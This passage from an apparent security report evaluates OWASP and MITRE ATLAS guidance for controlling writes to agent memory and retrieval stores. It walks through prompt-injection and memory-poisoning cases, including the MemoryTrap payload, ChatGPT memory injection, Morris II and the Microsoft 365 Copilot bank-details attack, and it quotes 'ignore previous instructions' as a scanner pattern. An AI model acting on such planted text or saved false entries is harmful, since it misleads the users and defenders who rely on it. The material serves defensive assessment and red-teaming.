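| Require two factors before using high-impact memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like the LLM Top 10's retrieval logging, the last guideline scores zero because it governs reading rather than writing. This is a limitation of the test, since the guideline is one of the most useful when an agent saves something false.

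Much of the list condenses the older playbook. The scanning rule is stricter, since it applies to all new writes and to model outputs, using both fixed rules and AI. To follow it, an engineer needs a place to put the scanner. Biotrackr has an obvious one, because all saved messages pass through one piece of code, but Velida hasn't added a scanner there. Velida suggests starting with patterns such as "ignore previous instructions", which would catch only crude injections.

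Separation has to cover every store, including temporary ones. Biotrackr gives each conversation its own database partition, but all sessions share a cache of tool results. Velida's fix is to add the session's identifier to the cache key. The agent's database role is limited to a single account, which satisfies the least-privilege guideline, but the agent can still write and delete conversations in that account.

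ASI06 is weaker than the threat guide on integrity in the narrow sense of detecting tampering. The October draft listed tamper detection as one purpose of version control. The guidelines that Velida quotes keep version control but mention neither that purpose nor hashes or signatures. Encryption at rest doesn't fill this gap, because an account with permission to edit an entry can still change it on an encrypted disk.

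The guideline to "prevent automatic re-ingestion of an agent's own generated outputs into trusted memory" is the only rule in either table that identifies a writer, the agent itself. It is meant to stop "bootstrap poisoning", in which an agent saves a mistake, later reads it back as established knowledge and builds on it. A tester could check compliance by having the agent produce a distinctive false statement and then looking for it in trusted memory.

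The words "automatic" and "trusted" matter because they allow an agent to save its conclusions to a separate, untrusted area, and a person to promote them to trusted memory later. Without such an area, a strict reading would rule out most agent memory, including the summaries that agents write when a session ends.

Velida considers Biotrackr compliant by design because it doesn't save raw tool results. But it does save the assistant's replies, which, unlike raw tool results, are the agent's own output, and it loads them again when a user reopens a conversation. Velida concedes that this is technically a form of re-ingestion and suggests filtering old messages as they load.

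The October draft also lacked the rule that unverified memory should expire. One reviewer of that draft wanted teams to treat memory like a cache and clear it at regular intervals. The published rule is narrower, since verified entries can stay. To apply it, teams need a field that records whether someone has verified an entry, and an expiry period for unverified entries, which OWASP does not specify. Velida proposes deleting conversations after 90 days, which is easy to configure but ignores whether entries have been verified.

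### When the authorised agent saves a false entry

In the earlier build-server example, an attacker's ticket comment led the copilot to save "alerts from this host are benign" to its memory (B). Suppose the copilot read that ticket because an analyst had asked about the latest alert. The memory write passes authentication because the copilot made it.

| Control | Does it stop the write? | What it still does |
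|---|---|---|
| Authentication and least privilege | No | Keeps the copilot from changing the runbooks (C) |
| Signatures | No, the memory service signs the false entry | Reveal later edits |
| Content scanning | Probably not, since the sentence contains no instruction | Catches cruder attempts |
| Session isolation | No | Confines the entry to one session |
| Rate alerts | No, one write looks normal | Catch repeated reinforcement |
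| Ban on re-ingesting the agent's output | Yes, if it covers this memory | Sends the conclusion for review |
| Expiry | No | Shortens the time the entry can do harm |
| Two factors at retrieval | No | Keeps the entry out of use until someone verifies it |
| Versions and rollback | No | Remove the entry once someone finds it |

OWASP uses the term "confused deputy" for part of this problem: an agent has more privileges than the person it serves, and someone tricks it into misusing them. The recommended remedy is to limit the agent's rights and to check that whoever submits a prompt is authorised to request the action. That check would pass here, because the analyst who submitted the prompt is entitled to ask about alerts and the attacker never submitted a prompt.

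Limits on sources have the same weakness if the system treats the copilot, or the company's ticketing system, as the source. They work better if each entry inherits the trust level of the least trusted material that contributed to it. A conclusion drawn from an outsider's comment would then have low trust. But the copilot reads tickets constantly, so most of its conclusions might have low trust too.

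Validation by a second agent depends on the evidence it can see. If it reads the same ticket as the first agent, it will probably agree with it. It should consult records that the attacker can't change, which in this case excludes logs stored on the build server. Network records collected elsewhere might show the server contacting an unfamiliar address.

For truth-checking, OWASP recommends comparing new knowledge with trusted sources and previously established facts. A further difficulty is that trusted sources may not yet have the answer, because the analyst is still trying to find out whether the alerts are benign. Comparison with established facts also favours whichever entry was stored first. Once "benign" is in memory, a later, correct finding that the host is compromised looks anomalous.

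The ban on re-ingestion and the two-factor rule avoid some of these problems because they don't require a machine to recognise the lie. The ban keeps the conclusion out of trusted memory until someone reviews it. The two-factor rule requires, for example, both a good provenance score and a human-verified tag before the agent uses a high-impact entry, and an entry that can suppress security alerts surely qualifies. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security company's summary of the OWASP entry, likewise recommends human review for high-risk recalls.

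A small implementation choice can undo the two-factor rule. In sample code that Velida offers as a possible extension, every new message starts with a trust score of 1.0. Its influence then declines with age:

trust after *d* days = starting score × e^(−0.01*d*)

The function that loads old messages accepts a score of 0.5 or more, so an unverified message would remain eligible for about 69 days. A separate function for high-impact memory requires a score of at least 0.7, plus either human verification or an age of less than 24 hours. A poisoned message that nobody has reviewed would meet both requirements on its first day. A safer version would give unverified entries a low starting score and wouldn't let recency replace review.

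Human review can also fail. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a poisoned memory entry influences a copilot's check of a supplier payment. The copilot tells a finance operator that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. An analyst who approves the build-server entry should therefore see the original comment, its author and the underlying alerts, since the copilot's explanation may repeat the attacker's claim. The threat guide warns that attackers can flood reviewers with requests until they approve without looking, which is a good reason to reserve manual approval for entries that would suppress alerts or change a response.

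If the false entry gets through, rollback can remove it later, but the copilot may already have used it to close several tickets and write new memories about them. To find those tickets and memories, investigators need a record of which entries the copilot read before each write. Naming only "copilot" as the writer won't help. Biotrackr records which tools the agent called for each reply, which is a useful start but wouldn't identify the ticket or comment behind a false conclusion.

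### The ASI06 co-lead's reading

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) is an article by ASI06's co-lead about MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages. A malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks configuration, which controls scripts that run automatically. The payload also influenced the system prompt, so one approval could affect later sessions in unrelated projects, even after a reboot.

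The write path may differ from the build-server case because packages of this kind can run scripts during installation, with the user's file permissions. If the payload arrived that way, the agent never had to decide to save anything, and a scanner inside its memory-saving function would have missed it. File permissions that prevent installers from changing memory files would help, as would signatures that the agent verifies when it reads those files, as long as the installer can't access the key.

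The co-lead is also concerned about hooks and local configuration files, because they too can shape every later interaction. ASI06's guidelines focus on memory entries, so a team could protect every entry without protecting the file that determines how the agent loads them.

Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. The change reduced the authority that stored text has when the agent reads it, but did not restrict who can write it. The co-lead calls this the right fix for the specific path, but warns that other tools may still trust memory implicitly. The copilot could likewise receive its saved conclusions as evidence to check, never as standing instructions.

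The article recommends giving memory the same scrutiny as credentials and execution paths, and raises the question of whether systems have enough "validation, separation, or visibility". It doesn't give specific write controls, so ASI06's guidelines are more concrete.

### Later OWASP material

On 2 December 2026, OWASP (2025) still listed the December 2025 edition. In November 2026, OWASP had published Parts 2 and 3 of version 2 of its *GenAI Data Security Best Practices*. A team writing a memory policy now should compare those parts with ASI06 before citing ASI06 as OWASP's latest position.

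Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes a free OWASP software tool, designed around ASI06, that takes snapshots, supports rollback and classifies the sources of memory entries.

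## Turning OWASP advice into checks that pass or fail

A ranked risk list sets priorities, while a verification standard lists requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met. The 2025 vector entry advises accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, but two assessors could inspect the same index and reach opposite results without either making a mistake. If the requirement were that only the ingestion service can insert entries, both would run the same test.

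OWASP's standard of this kind is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). OWASP modelled it on ASVS, its standard for web applications, and presents it as the source of detailed controls for the risks in both its AI Top 10 lists. In August 2026, the latest stable version was 1.0, which has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Work on version 1.01 had begun.

*序文*, the preface to a pre-release draft in a partly translated Japanese edition, explains that every requirement begins with "Verify that" and that an assessor must be able to decide whether it is met through testing, inspection or audit. For a write permission, an assessor could test it by attempting an insert, inspect the database's permission settings, or audit who approved them.

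### Levels and numbers

Each AISVS requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for high-value targets and other systems that need to withstand sophisticated attacks. OWASP suggests that most production systems aim for at least Level 2.

The example security copilot belongs at Level 2 or higher, since a wrong conclusion can leave an intrusion unnoticed. There is also a good case for Level 3, because attackers gain a lot from misleading a security team's tools. But each organisation chooses its target level, and OWASP lists internal tools among the uses for Level 1. So a company could classify the copilot as an internal tool, meet every Level 1 requirement and truthfully report that it followed AISVS at that level.

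Identifiers combine the chapter, section and requirement numbers, so C9.4.3 is the third requirement in section 4 of chapter 9. OWASP recommends adding the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because numbers can change between releases and an identifier without a version refers to the latest text. The draft had 14 chapters, so a number copied from it may refer to a different requirement in version 1.0. OWASP locks the folder for each stable release, so the 1.0 folder is the safest place to copy wording and levels from.

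### Where to look for write requirements

Chapter 8 covers memory, embeddings and vector databases, so it deals with both kinds of store that OWASP's Top 10 lists divide between them. It is the natural starting point, but the chapter titles suggest that a reviewer will need others too:

| What the reviewer is checking | AISVS chapters to read with chapter 8 |
|---|---|
| Direct writes to the database | 5, access control and identity |
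| Automatic ingestion | 2, input validation |
| The agent's own writes | 9, agentic security; 10, Model Context Protocol |
| Changes to the configuration that names the sources | 4, infrastructure, configuration and deployment |
| Records of who wrote what | 12, monitoring and logging |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Beard reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article from the assurance company LRQA, that chapter 10 of AISVS requires authorisation for individual tools and screening of tool responses for hidden instructions before they enter the model's context. If the copilot saves its conclusions through an MCP tool, tool-level authorisation can limit which agents may call that tool. Screening works earlier, by keeping some malicious text out of the context the model uses to decide what to save.

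The draft preface to AISVS excludes general application security, such as protection against SQL injection (tricking an application into running an attacker's database commands), and directs readers to ASVS for it. An assessment based only on AISVS might therefore miss a flaw of this kind that lets an attacker rewrite the copilot's memory.

### Testable requirements under the concreteness test

OWASP gives C9.4.3 as an example requirement: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." It concerns an agent's keys, so it applies only indirectly to stores. *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, a chapter in version 0.0.1 of the LLM Security Verification Standard, has requirements that address memory directly. That standard is older than AISVS and separate from it. The three requirements below apply at all three of its levels.

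| Requirement, shortened | Store | Writer | Operation | Mechanism | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS C9.4.3: agent credentials rotate on a defined schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Older standard, 4.1: conversational memory does not mix up users' prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Older standard, 4.2: long-term storage is segregated so that users cannot read others' data or inject false records for them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
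| Older standard, 4.4: vector databases and caches require authentication | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All four receive the point for a check, which none of the mitigations in the 2025 vector entry did. Their scores on the other points vary as much as those of the risk lists.

Requirement 4.2 gets full marks, but it would do little to protect the copilot. In the build-server example, no user injects a record for another user, so the system would still meet the requirement. If all the analysts share one memory, there may be no boundary between users to test.

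Requirement 4.4 calls for authentication of "consumers", a term that could mean every program that connects or only those that read. Authentication establishes who is connecting but doesn't limit what they can do, so an analyst with a valid login might still be able to delete a runbook.

### What an assessor would ask for

The next table applies the "Verify that" form to the copilot. Its four statements are illustrations, not AISVS requirements, so they have no AISVS number or level.

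| Verify that... | Evidence to request | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| only the publishing account can insert, change or delete runbooks (C) | A list of permissions; attempted writes from the publishing account, an analyst's account and the copilot's account | An account other than the publishing account succeeds |
| the ingestion service validates each document before embedding it (A) | Pipeline settings; logs from a test document containing hidden text | The embedding step starts before validation ends, or despite a rejection |
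| every saved conclusion (B) has a recorded source and writer | A search for blank fields; a sample traced back to the original tickets | A field is blank or points to the wrong source |
| unverified conclusions (B) expire after 30 days | The expiry setting; a dated test entry | The copilot can still retrieve the entry on day 31 |

For the permission check, the assessor has to know which actions each database permission allows. According to the documentation for ScyllaDB, a database that supports vector search, inserting vectors requires the MODIFY permission on a table, searching them requires SELECT, and creating or dropping a vector index requires ALTER. An assessor could ask for every account that holds MODIFY or ALTER on the runbook table. ALTER is easy to forget, but someone who drops the index can stop the copilot from finding any runbook by vector search, even though the text remains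 in the table.

In CQL, the query language that ScyllaDB shares with Apache Cassandra, the MODIFY permission covers updates and deletions as well as inserts. A company that wanted the ingestion service to add entries but never delete them couldn't enforce that with table permissions alone. It would need to put a small insert-only service in front of the database, and the assessor would have to test that service too.

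Validation has to come before embedding, partly because a late rejection can leave vectors in the index if one job both embeds and stores the text. The assessor also needs to test a harmless version of the hidden-text document, because a pipeline that rejects everything would otherwise appear to pass.

A search for blank fields is quick but tests only whether the records are complete. The records would pass even if every entry listed "copilot" as both writer and source. Tracing a sample of entries to the original tickets takes longer but is more informative. To test expiry, the assessor should ask the copilot a question that the old entry would answer, since a deleted entry may survive in a cache or in a summary the copilot wrote from it.

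Assessors can take some of these procedures from the AISVS research wiki, which lists audit steps, tools and evidence for each requirement, along with known gaps such as immature tools. Beard also advises against treating AISVS as an annual checklist and suggests building its requirements into code review and automated release pipelines. LRQA sells security testing, so it benefits from frequent assessment, but the advice suits write permissions well because one new service account can invalidate last month's result.

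### Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard is an open-source tool that implements some of these checks. The package was available by May 2026, and Help Net Security covered it on 1 June. *The Problem*, a developer's post introducing the tool, describes it as an OWASP incubator project, OWASP's label for early-stage projects. The project's package page calls it the reference implementation of ASI06, working code that shows how to apply that entry.

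The tool sits between the agent and its memory store and screens every read and write. When the agent tries to save something, detectors look for signs of prompt injection and for secrets or personal data. The organisation's policy file then determines how the tool responds, including what it blocks. For values that should never change, such as a user's ID, the tool keeps a SHA-256 hash as a baseline and flags any later mismatch.

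The baseline helps catch writes that bypass the tool. A program that connects directly to the database avoids the detectors, but a value it changes will no longer match its hash. This would suit the copilot's runbooks (C), which change rarely and only after approval, better than its saved conclusions (B), because the copilot constantly adds conclusions and a new entry has no baseline.

Like other content scanners, the detectors would probably miss the false build-server entry, so stopping it would depend on a policy that treats conclusions drawn from outside tickets as untrusted.

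The published results are encouraging, but the project tested the tool on only 40 hand-picked payloads. Help Net Security reports a recall (the share of attacks detected) of 92.5% and a delay of 59 microseconds. If all 40 payloads were attacks, the tool caught 37 and missed three. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The result will also overstate the tool's recall if the people who chose the payloads wrote the detection rules.

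According to a project update on GitHub, version 0.3.0 detects 94.2% of attacks on a benchmark called AgentThreatBench when its machine-learning detector is on. That figure doesn't measure false alarms. A tool that rejected every memory would score 100%, so a team should also run the tool on a few weeks of its own legitimate entries. Someone replying to the update argues from production experience that systems need a second defence for memories that get past the scanner.

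Version 0.3.0 can also scan an exported memory file and produce a report in SARIF, a standard format for security findings, which an assessor could keep as evidence. This version can also run as a separate service that scans text sent by other programs. The example request in the update contains only the text of the entry, so an organisation that used the service this way would still need another control to check whether the writer had permission.

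### The Agent Control Standard

Agent Memory Guard protects only the agents whose developers have installed it. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to give every agent platform common points where an organisation can enforce its rules. Fogel (2026) argues in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that this is needed because controls don't follow an agent from one system to the next. An agent might start in a programmer's editor, call an MCP server, run on a build machine and then write to an online application, and its identity can change at each step.

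OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* proposes middleware hooks, points at which a platform pauses and passes a pending action to outside code. With a hook for memory writes, the copilot's platform would pause before saving one of the model's conclusions, check the request against the company's policy, and commit the entry only if the policy allowed it. The company could then use the same rule on several platforms.

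OWASP's summary doesn't mention hooks for memory writes specifically. A general hook on tool calls could cover an agent that saves memories by calling a tool, but it might miss summaries saved during compaction, which may not involve a tool call. Before relying on ACS, a team should check in the specification that a hook runs before every kind of memory write, that the policy can block the write, and that the request identifies the entry's source. Without the source, the policy could evaluate only the text, much like a content scanner.

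ACS is also at an early stage. Its creators released version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced it as part of its own project on 2 September. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, a launch announcement, invites developers of agent platforms to take part. Their participation is essential because a customer can't attach a policy to a hook the platform doesn't have. The security company Pillar, Fogel's employer and a founding contributor, is adopting ACS in its own products. For the copilot, a buyer would have to ask whether the agent platform supports the standard.

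### Who chooses the trusted writers

A requirement can be testable and still leave the most important decision to the organisation. C9.4.3 requires credentials to rotate on "a defined schedule" but lets the organisation choose the schedule, so a company that changes its agents' keys every five years, as scheduled, would pass.

Write permissions work the same way. An assessor can confirm that only accounts on an approved list can change the runbooks, but a company could put all 200 of its analysts on that list and pass. A good assessor will question the list, but that is a judgement about risk, and OWASP explicitly leaves risk assessment methods out of AISVS. The company should therefore record why each account on the list needs write access.

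AISVS and ACS are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or an internal policy requires them. OWASP and Beard both suggest citing specific AISVS requirements when buying AI products. A clause that requires only "AISVS compliance" lets the supplier choose the version, the level and perhaps which stores are covered. For the copilot, the contract should specify all three, list the accounts allowed to write to each store, and give the customer the right to repeat the tests after the supplier changes the system.

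## Tracing write attacks to mitigations in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS users start from an attack and look up its mitigations, whereas an AISVS assessor starts from a requirement. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

The 2026.07 release covers agent memory better than retrieval stores. Agent memory has its own mitigation, Memory Hardening, which MITRE rewrote on 31 July 2026 to include access control, provenance, rollback and auditing. For poisoned retrieval stores, the release offers only filters on retrieved text and advice to run attack exercises.

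### How to follow a technique to its mitigations

ATLAS has 16 tactics, such as Initial Access (getting into the system) and Persistence (keeping access to it). Each technique belongs to at least one tactic and has an identifier, such as AML.T0070 for RAG Poisoning. A suffix such as .000 marks a sub-technique, a more specific version of the technique.

Techniques also have a maturity label. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the label describes the evidence behind a technique's use, and "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence, with "Realized" reserved for techniques that real attackers have used. The label doesn't measure how common or harmful an attack is.

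Case studies describe attacks as numbered steps, with a technique for each step. MITRE classes them as exercises, which researchers carried out, or incidents.

The ATLAS data file stores the links between techniques and mitigations under the mitigations, so the entry for RAG Poisoning (T0070) lists no mitigations. To find them, a reader has to search the file for "mitigates" links with T0070 as their target. Each link includes a sentence or two on how the mitigation applies to that technique, and this text is sometimes more specific than the mitigation's main description.

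A parent technique and its sub-techniques can link to different mitigations, so it helps to search for each separately. Memory Hardening, for example, is linked to AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) and its Memory sub-technique, but not to the Thread sub-technique. A missing link doesn't prove that a control would fail, since MITRE may not have considered the pairing, but a team that chooses controls by following links will overlook that control.

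ATLAS grew from 26 mitigations in September 2025 to 37 in release 2026.07, so a gap in one release may be filled in the next. A team that cites a gap should record the release number and check the ATLAS updates page for a newer release.

### Six techniques and their write paths

Six techniques cover most of the ways an attacker can write to the example copilot's stores. The table lists the two forms of context poisoning separately because they have different mitigations.

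| Technique | How the content gets in | Tactic | Maturity | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | The attacker puts a document where the system will index it | Persistence | Demonstrated | Generative AI Guardrails (M0020), AI Red Team (M0035) |
| False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) | The attacker hides a fake document inside an ordinary one | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | Generative AI Guardrails |
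| Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | The agent saves the attacker's text | Persistence | Demonstrated | Memory Hardening (M0031), AI Red Team |
| Context Poisoning: Thread (T0080.001) | The text stays in a long or shared conversation | Persistence | Demonstrated | AI Red Team |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | The attacker changes settings, including the list of knowledge sources | Persistence, Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | AI Red Team |
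| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | The attacker sends an email, files a ticket or edits a shared document | Initial Access, Persistence | Demonstrated | None |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | The attacker changes data that an agent's tool looks up | Persistence | Feasible | Generative AI Guardrails |

RAG Poisoning and Prompt Infiltration often describe the same event. Prompt Infiltration covers the entry point, such as email, OneDrive or Jira in MITRE's examples, while RAG Poisoning covers what ends up in the index. Prompt Infiltration also involves malicious prompts, whereas RAG Poisoning includes content that is merely false. For example, if an attacker adds a ticket comment calling a build server's alerts a known false positive, RAG Poisoning fits better because the comment contains no instruction.

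False RAG Entry Injection is a problem for provenance. An outsider's ticket might contain text laid out like a separate search result, with its own title, author and date. The index holds one entry, correctly attributed to the outsider, but the model may read it as two documents and treat the invented author as real. An administrator won't find the second document in the index, so, as MITRE notes, nobody can delete it directly. The copilot should therefore take authors and dates only from the database's own fields, never from the text of an entry.

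Tool Data Poisoning covers sources that an agent queries through a tool, such as the copilot's threat feed. It overlaps with RAG Poisoning because its definition includes search indexes and knowledge bases. MITRE rates it only as feasible, but an older case study shows how public submissions can distort threat data. In 2020, McAfee researchers traced an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family to a batch of altered samples submitted to VirusTotal, a virus-sharing platform. Some of the samples couldn't run but were still classified as that ransomware.

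In the Thread sub-technique, one malicious message in a Slack channel can influence how an agent treats everyone else in that channel. The message can also outlast the conversation if the agent saves a summary of its history to long-term memory.

A configuration change can do more damage than any single malicious entry. An attacker who modifies a shared configuration can replace the knowledge sources for every agent that uses it, or switch off the approval step that would have stopped a bad write.

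None of the six techniques specifically covers someone with database access who changes a vector but not its text. Deletion is also poorly covered. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) is about agents deleting data to interrupt a service, not quietly removing the one entry that records a host as compromised.

Searching by technique can also miss relevant cases. Morris II is a research demonstration of a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. The researchers emailed a self-copying prompt to an assistant, which stored it in its retrieval database. MITRE files that step under AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053), so a search for RAG Poisoning wouldn't find it. The classification also changes the advice a reader finds, because MITRE links T0053 to 12 mitigations and RAG Poisoning to two.

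Other MITRE catalogues don't fill the gaps yet. Many ATLAS techniques refer to an equivalent in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, but none of these six does. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both affect, such as files or database records. MITRE has defined no such objects on *Memory*, the D3FEND page for the memory technique, and invites readers to contribute some.

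### Memory Hardening before and after the revision

PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, a third-party copy, preserves the earlier text. That text recommended requiring external authentication and validation for updates to an agent's memory, performing "semantic integrity checks" on retrieved memories before the agent acts on them, and monitoring memory and having a process for repairing it after poisoning.

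The revised entry is longer and follows a memory from creation to deletion and recovery. MITRE applies it to saved preferences, conversation summaries, stored chat history and other lasting state that an agent uses.

Access control comes first. A memory service should authenticate each operation and authorise it within the right user, tenant (one customer's area in a shared system), agent and session. In the copilot, this could stop a session about one investigation from rewriting another investigation's conclusion. As with OWASP's session isolation, the team would still have to decide which conclusions analysts share.

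MITRE then calls for security policies that limit the size of memory and how often it changes, require validation of its integrity, and set rules for keeping and deleting entries. It gives no numbers and doesn't name a method for checking integrity, so a team could meet that requirement with signatures or with a weaker check that anyone with database access could defeat.

For provenance, the system should record the source of every update and keep a history that includes known good versions. Administrators can then quarantine or roll back suspicious records. Quarantine is useful when nobody yet knows whether an entry is false, because it stops the copilot from using the entry but keeps it as evidence. Rollback requires knowing which earlier version was good.

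In the last group, MITRE recommends auditing security-relevant reads as well as writes. It also recommends watching for unusually frequent updates and for repeated "self-authored" ones, where an agent keeps reinforcing its own claims.

The two versions score as follows on the concreteness test:

| Version and control | Store | Writer | Operation | Mechanism | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
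| Earlier: external authentication and validation before an agent updates memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Earlier: semantic checks on retrieved memories | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier: monitoring and repair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Revised: authenticate operations and authorise them by scope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Revised: security policies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Revised: provenance, versions and rollback | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
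| Revised: auditing and monitoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The revised access rule gets the writer point because it blocks anyone outside an entry's scope. A tester can check this by trying to change another user's memory. Auditing gets the check point because a tester can save an entry and look for it in the log, although "security-relevant" is somewhat open to interpretation.

The revision mainly improves the supporting controls. Both versions have a top-scoring write rule, but the earlier rule required something outside the agent to validate an update, while the revised one requires the writer to be authenticated and in scope.

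The revised access rule would let the copilot save the false build-server conclusion, "alerts from this host are benign", because the copilot is an authenticated agent writing to its own memory. External validation might have stopped the entry if the validator had independent evidence. The revised text still mentions validating integrity, but that could mean only checking for tampering. A team should keep the earlier requirement for external validation alongside the new controls.

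The text linking Memory Hardening to the memory technique restores some of the detail lost from the mitigation's main description. It describes the mitigation as controlling what an agent may save and preventing saved data from becoming "higher-authority instructions". The AI Red Team links for context poisoning add trust labels, expiry and letting users see what the agent has saved. Readers who stop at the main description will miss the Memory Hardening detail and may never open the AI Red Team links.

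A case study involving ChatGPT (AML.CS0066) shows why an AI system shouldn't treat saved text as instructions. Researchers hid a prompt in an email or document that the victim's ChatGPT account could access. The prompt caused ChatGPT to create or change memories containing instructions to retain sensitive information and carry out the attackers' actions in later conversations. Per-user authorisation would probably have allowed these writes, because ChatGPT was updating the memory of the user it was serving. If ChatGPT had treated the memories as information rather than instructions, they would have been less useful to the attackers.

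MITRE says content filtering does not replace access control, isolation, provenance, integrity or recovery. It names OWASP Agent Memory Guard and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source implementations of the mitigation. It also lists two memory products, Mem0 and LangGraph Persistence, which it says support parts of the mitigation. A buyer would still need to check each product against all four groups of controls.

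Attackers can also exploit timing. Some agents can't use certain tools while untrusted text is in the conversation, and a team might apply this rule to the tool that saves memories. Attackers can respond with an instruction that waits for the user's next message, a technique MITRE calls Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094). ATLAS links no mitigation to this technique. For the copilot, the restriction should last as long as the outsider's text stays in the conversation, and any summary should keep the lower trust level.

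### Whether retrieval stores get equal treatment

Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) covers model registries (stores of trained models), production models and training data. MITRE recommends giving only approved users access to training data. It doesn't mention retrieval indexes or link this mitigation to RAG Poisoning, although the mitigation looks like the retrieval-store counterpart to Memory Hardening and "data at rest" would ordinarily include an indexed wiki page.

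One of its links refers to restricting write access to "model registries and AI artifact stores". A vector database might count as an artifact store, but the linked technique covers models and data files that contain malware. A false wiki page isn't malware, so a team would have to interpret the wording loosely to apply it to a retrieval index.

Several other mitigations contain suitable controls for the wrong kind of data:

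| Mitigation | What it could do for an index | What its links cover instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | Remove poisoned documents before indexing | Poisoned training data and datasets |
| Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) | Detect an altered document pack by its checksum | Models, datasets and other supply-chain artifacts |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) | Record each document's source and changes | Training data, dataset supply chains and falsely trusted datasets |
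| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (M0026) | Stop the copilot's account from changing runbooks | Misuse of tools, data collection and data destruction |
| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (M0033) | Check documents outside the agent | Prompt injection, misuse of tools and data theft |

None of these has a link to RAG Poisoning, False RAG Entry Injection or Tool Data Poisoning.

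Evidence supports the concern with models and training data. In another ATLAS case study, Trend Micro researchers found more than 8,000 misconfigured private container registries (stores of packaged software) on the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to write, and many held AI models that an attacker could have replaced. The same mistake could expose a vector database, which is a reason to extend the rule to retrieval stores.

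ATLAS links Generative AI Guardrails to all three retrieval and tool-data techniques. Its retrieval guardrails filter documents before they enter the model's context, checking for untrusted sources, malicious instructions and irrelevant or sensitive content. This also works on entries that got into the index before anyone restricted write access. But the false entry stays in the store, where another assistant with weaker filters could still read it, and the filter has to catch it every time the system retrieves it.

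AI Red Team, which MITRE added on 21 July 2026, is the mitigation that comes closest to write control. For RAG Poisoning, it advises testers to plant malicious or misleading content in representative ingestion sources, then improve "source authorization, provenance, content validation, indexing controls, and retrieval-time filtering". These are nearly the right controls for the copilot's reference index (A), but the advice only names them. It doesn't specify who may authorise a source or what an indexing control consists of. It would score three on the concreteness test, for the store, the operation and the check.

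ATLAS mentions write controls for retrieval stores but doesn't define them as it does for memory. A team that reads only the mitigation titles would miss them. Treating a red-team exercise as a preventive control would leave the index as open to write attacks as before.

The exercise is still worth running. For the copilot, a tester could put a harmless but distinctive false statement on a wiki page and another in an emailed ticket. The tester would then check whether the index accepted them and recorded the right sources, and whether the copilot repeated them or saved a conclusion based on them. MITRE recommends removing test data and persistent instructions afterwards, assigning each finding to an owner and retesting after the fix. The clean-up should include any memory the copilot derived from the test entries.

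ATLAS has more advice on protecting retrieval stores from unauthorized reads than from unauthorized writes. It links the technique for extracting data from a RAG database (T0085.000) to four mitigations: telemetry logging, two kinds of permission control for agents, and segmentation. It doesn't link RAG Poisoning to any access control. The access controls and logs in OWASP's 2025 vector entry are also aimed mainly at leaks.

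Until MITRE changes this, the simplest remedy is to apply the Memory Hardening controls to retrieval stores. A team would authenticate the ingestion service, limit it to its own collection, record the source of each document, keep earlier versions, and log every change. The limits on update frequency need adjusting because a routine sync may update thousands of entries at once.

### Tracing the Microsoft 365 Copilot case

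In August 2024, researchers from Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, tested whether an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give a user the wrong bank details for a payment (AML.CS0026). Copilot indexed every email that reached an inbox, even if the recipient never opened it, so anyone who could email an employee could write to the index.

MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps. The table lists the mitigations with a direct link to the technique at each one.

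| Step | What the researchers did | Technique | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned that Copilot indexes unopened email | T0064 | Limit Public Release of Information (M0000) |
| 2 | Used Copilot to develop the attack | T0047 | AI Telemetry Logging (M0024) |
| 3 | Found the markers that separate parts of Copilot's input | T0069.000 | Access controls at rest (M0005) and in production (M0019); Guardrails (M0020) |
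| 4 | Found the names of its search function and email object | T0069.001 | Access controls at rest (M0005); Guardrails |
| 5 | Wrote text that would match a question about bank details | T0066 | Guardrails |
| 6 | Refined the instructions on a separate copy of Copilot | T0065 | None |
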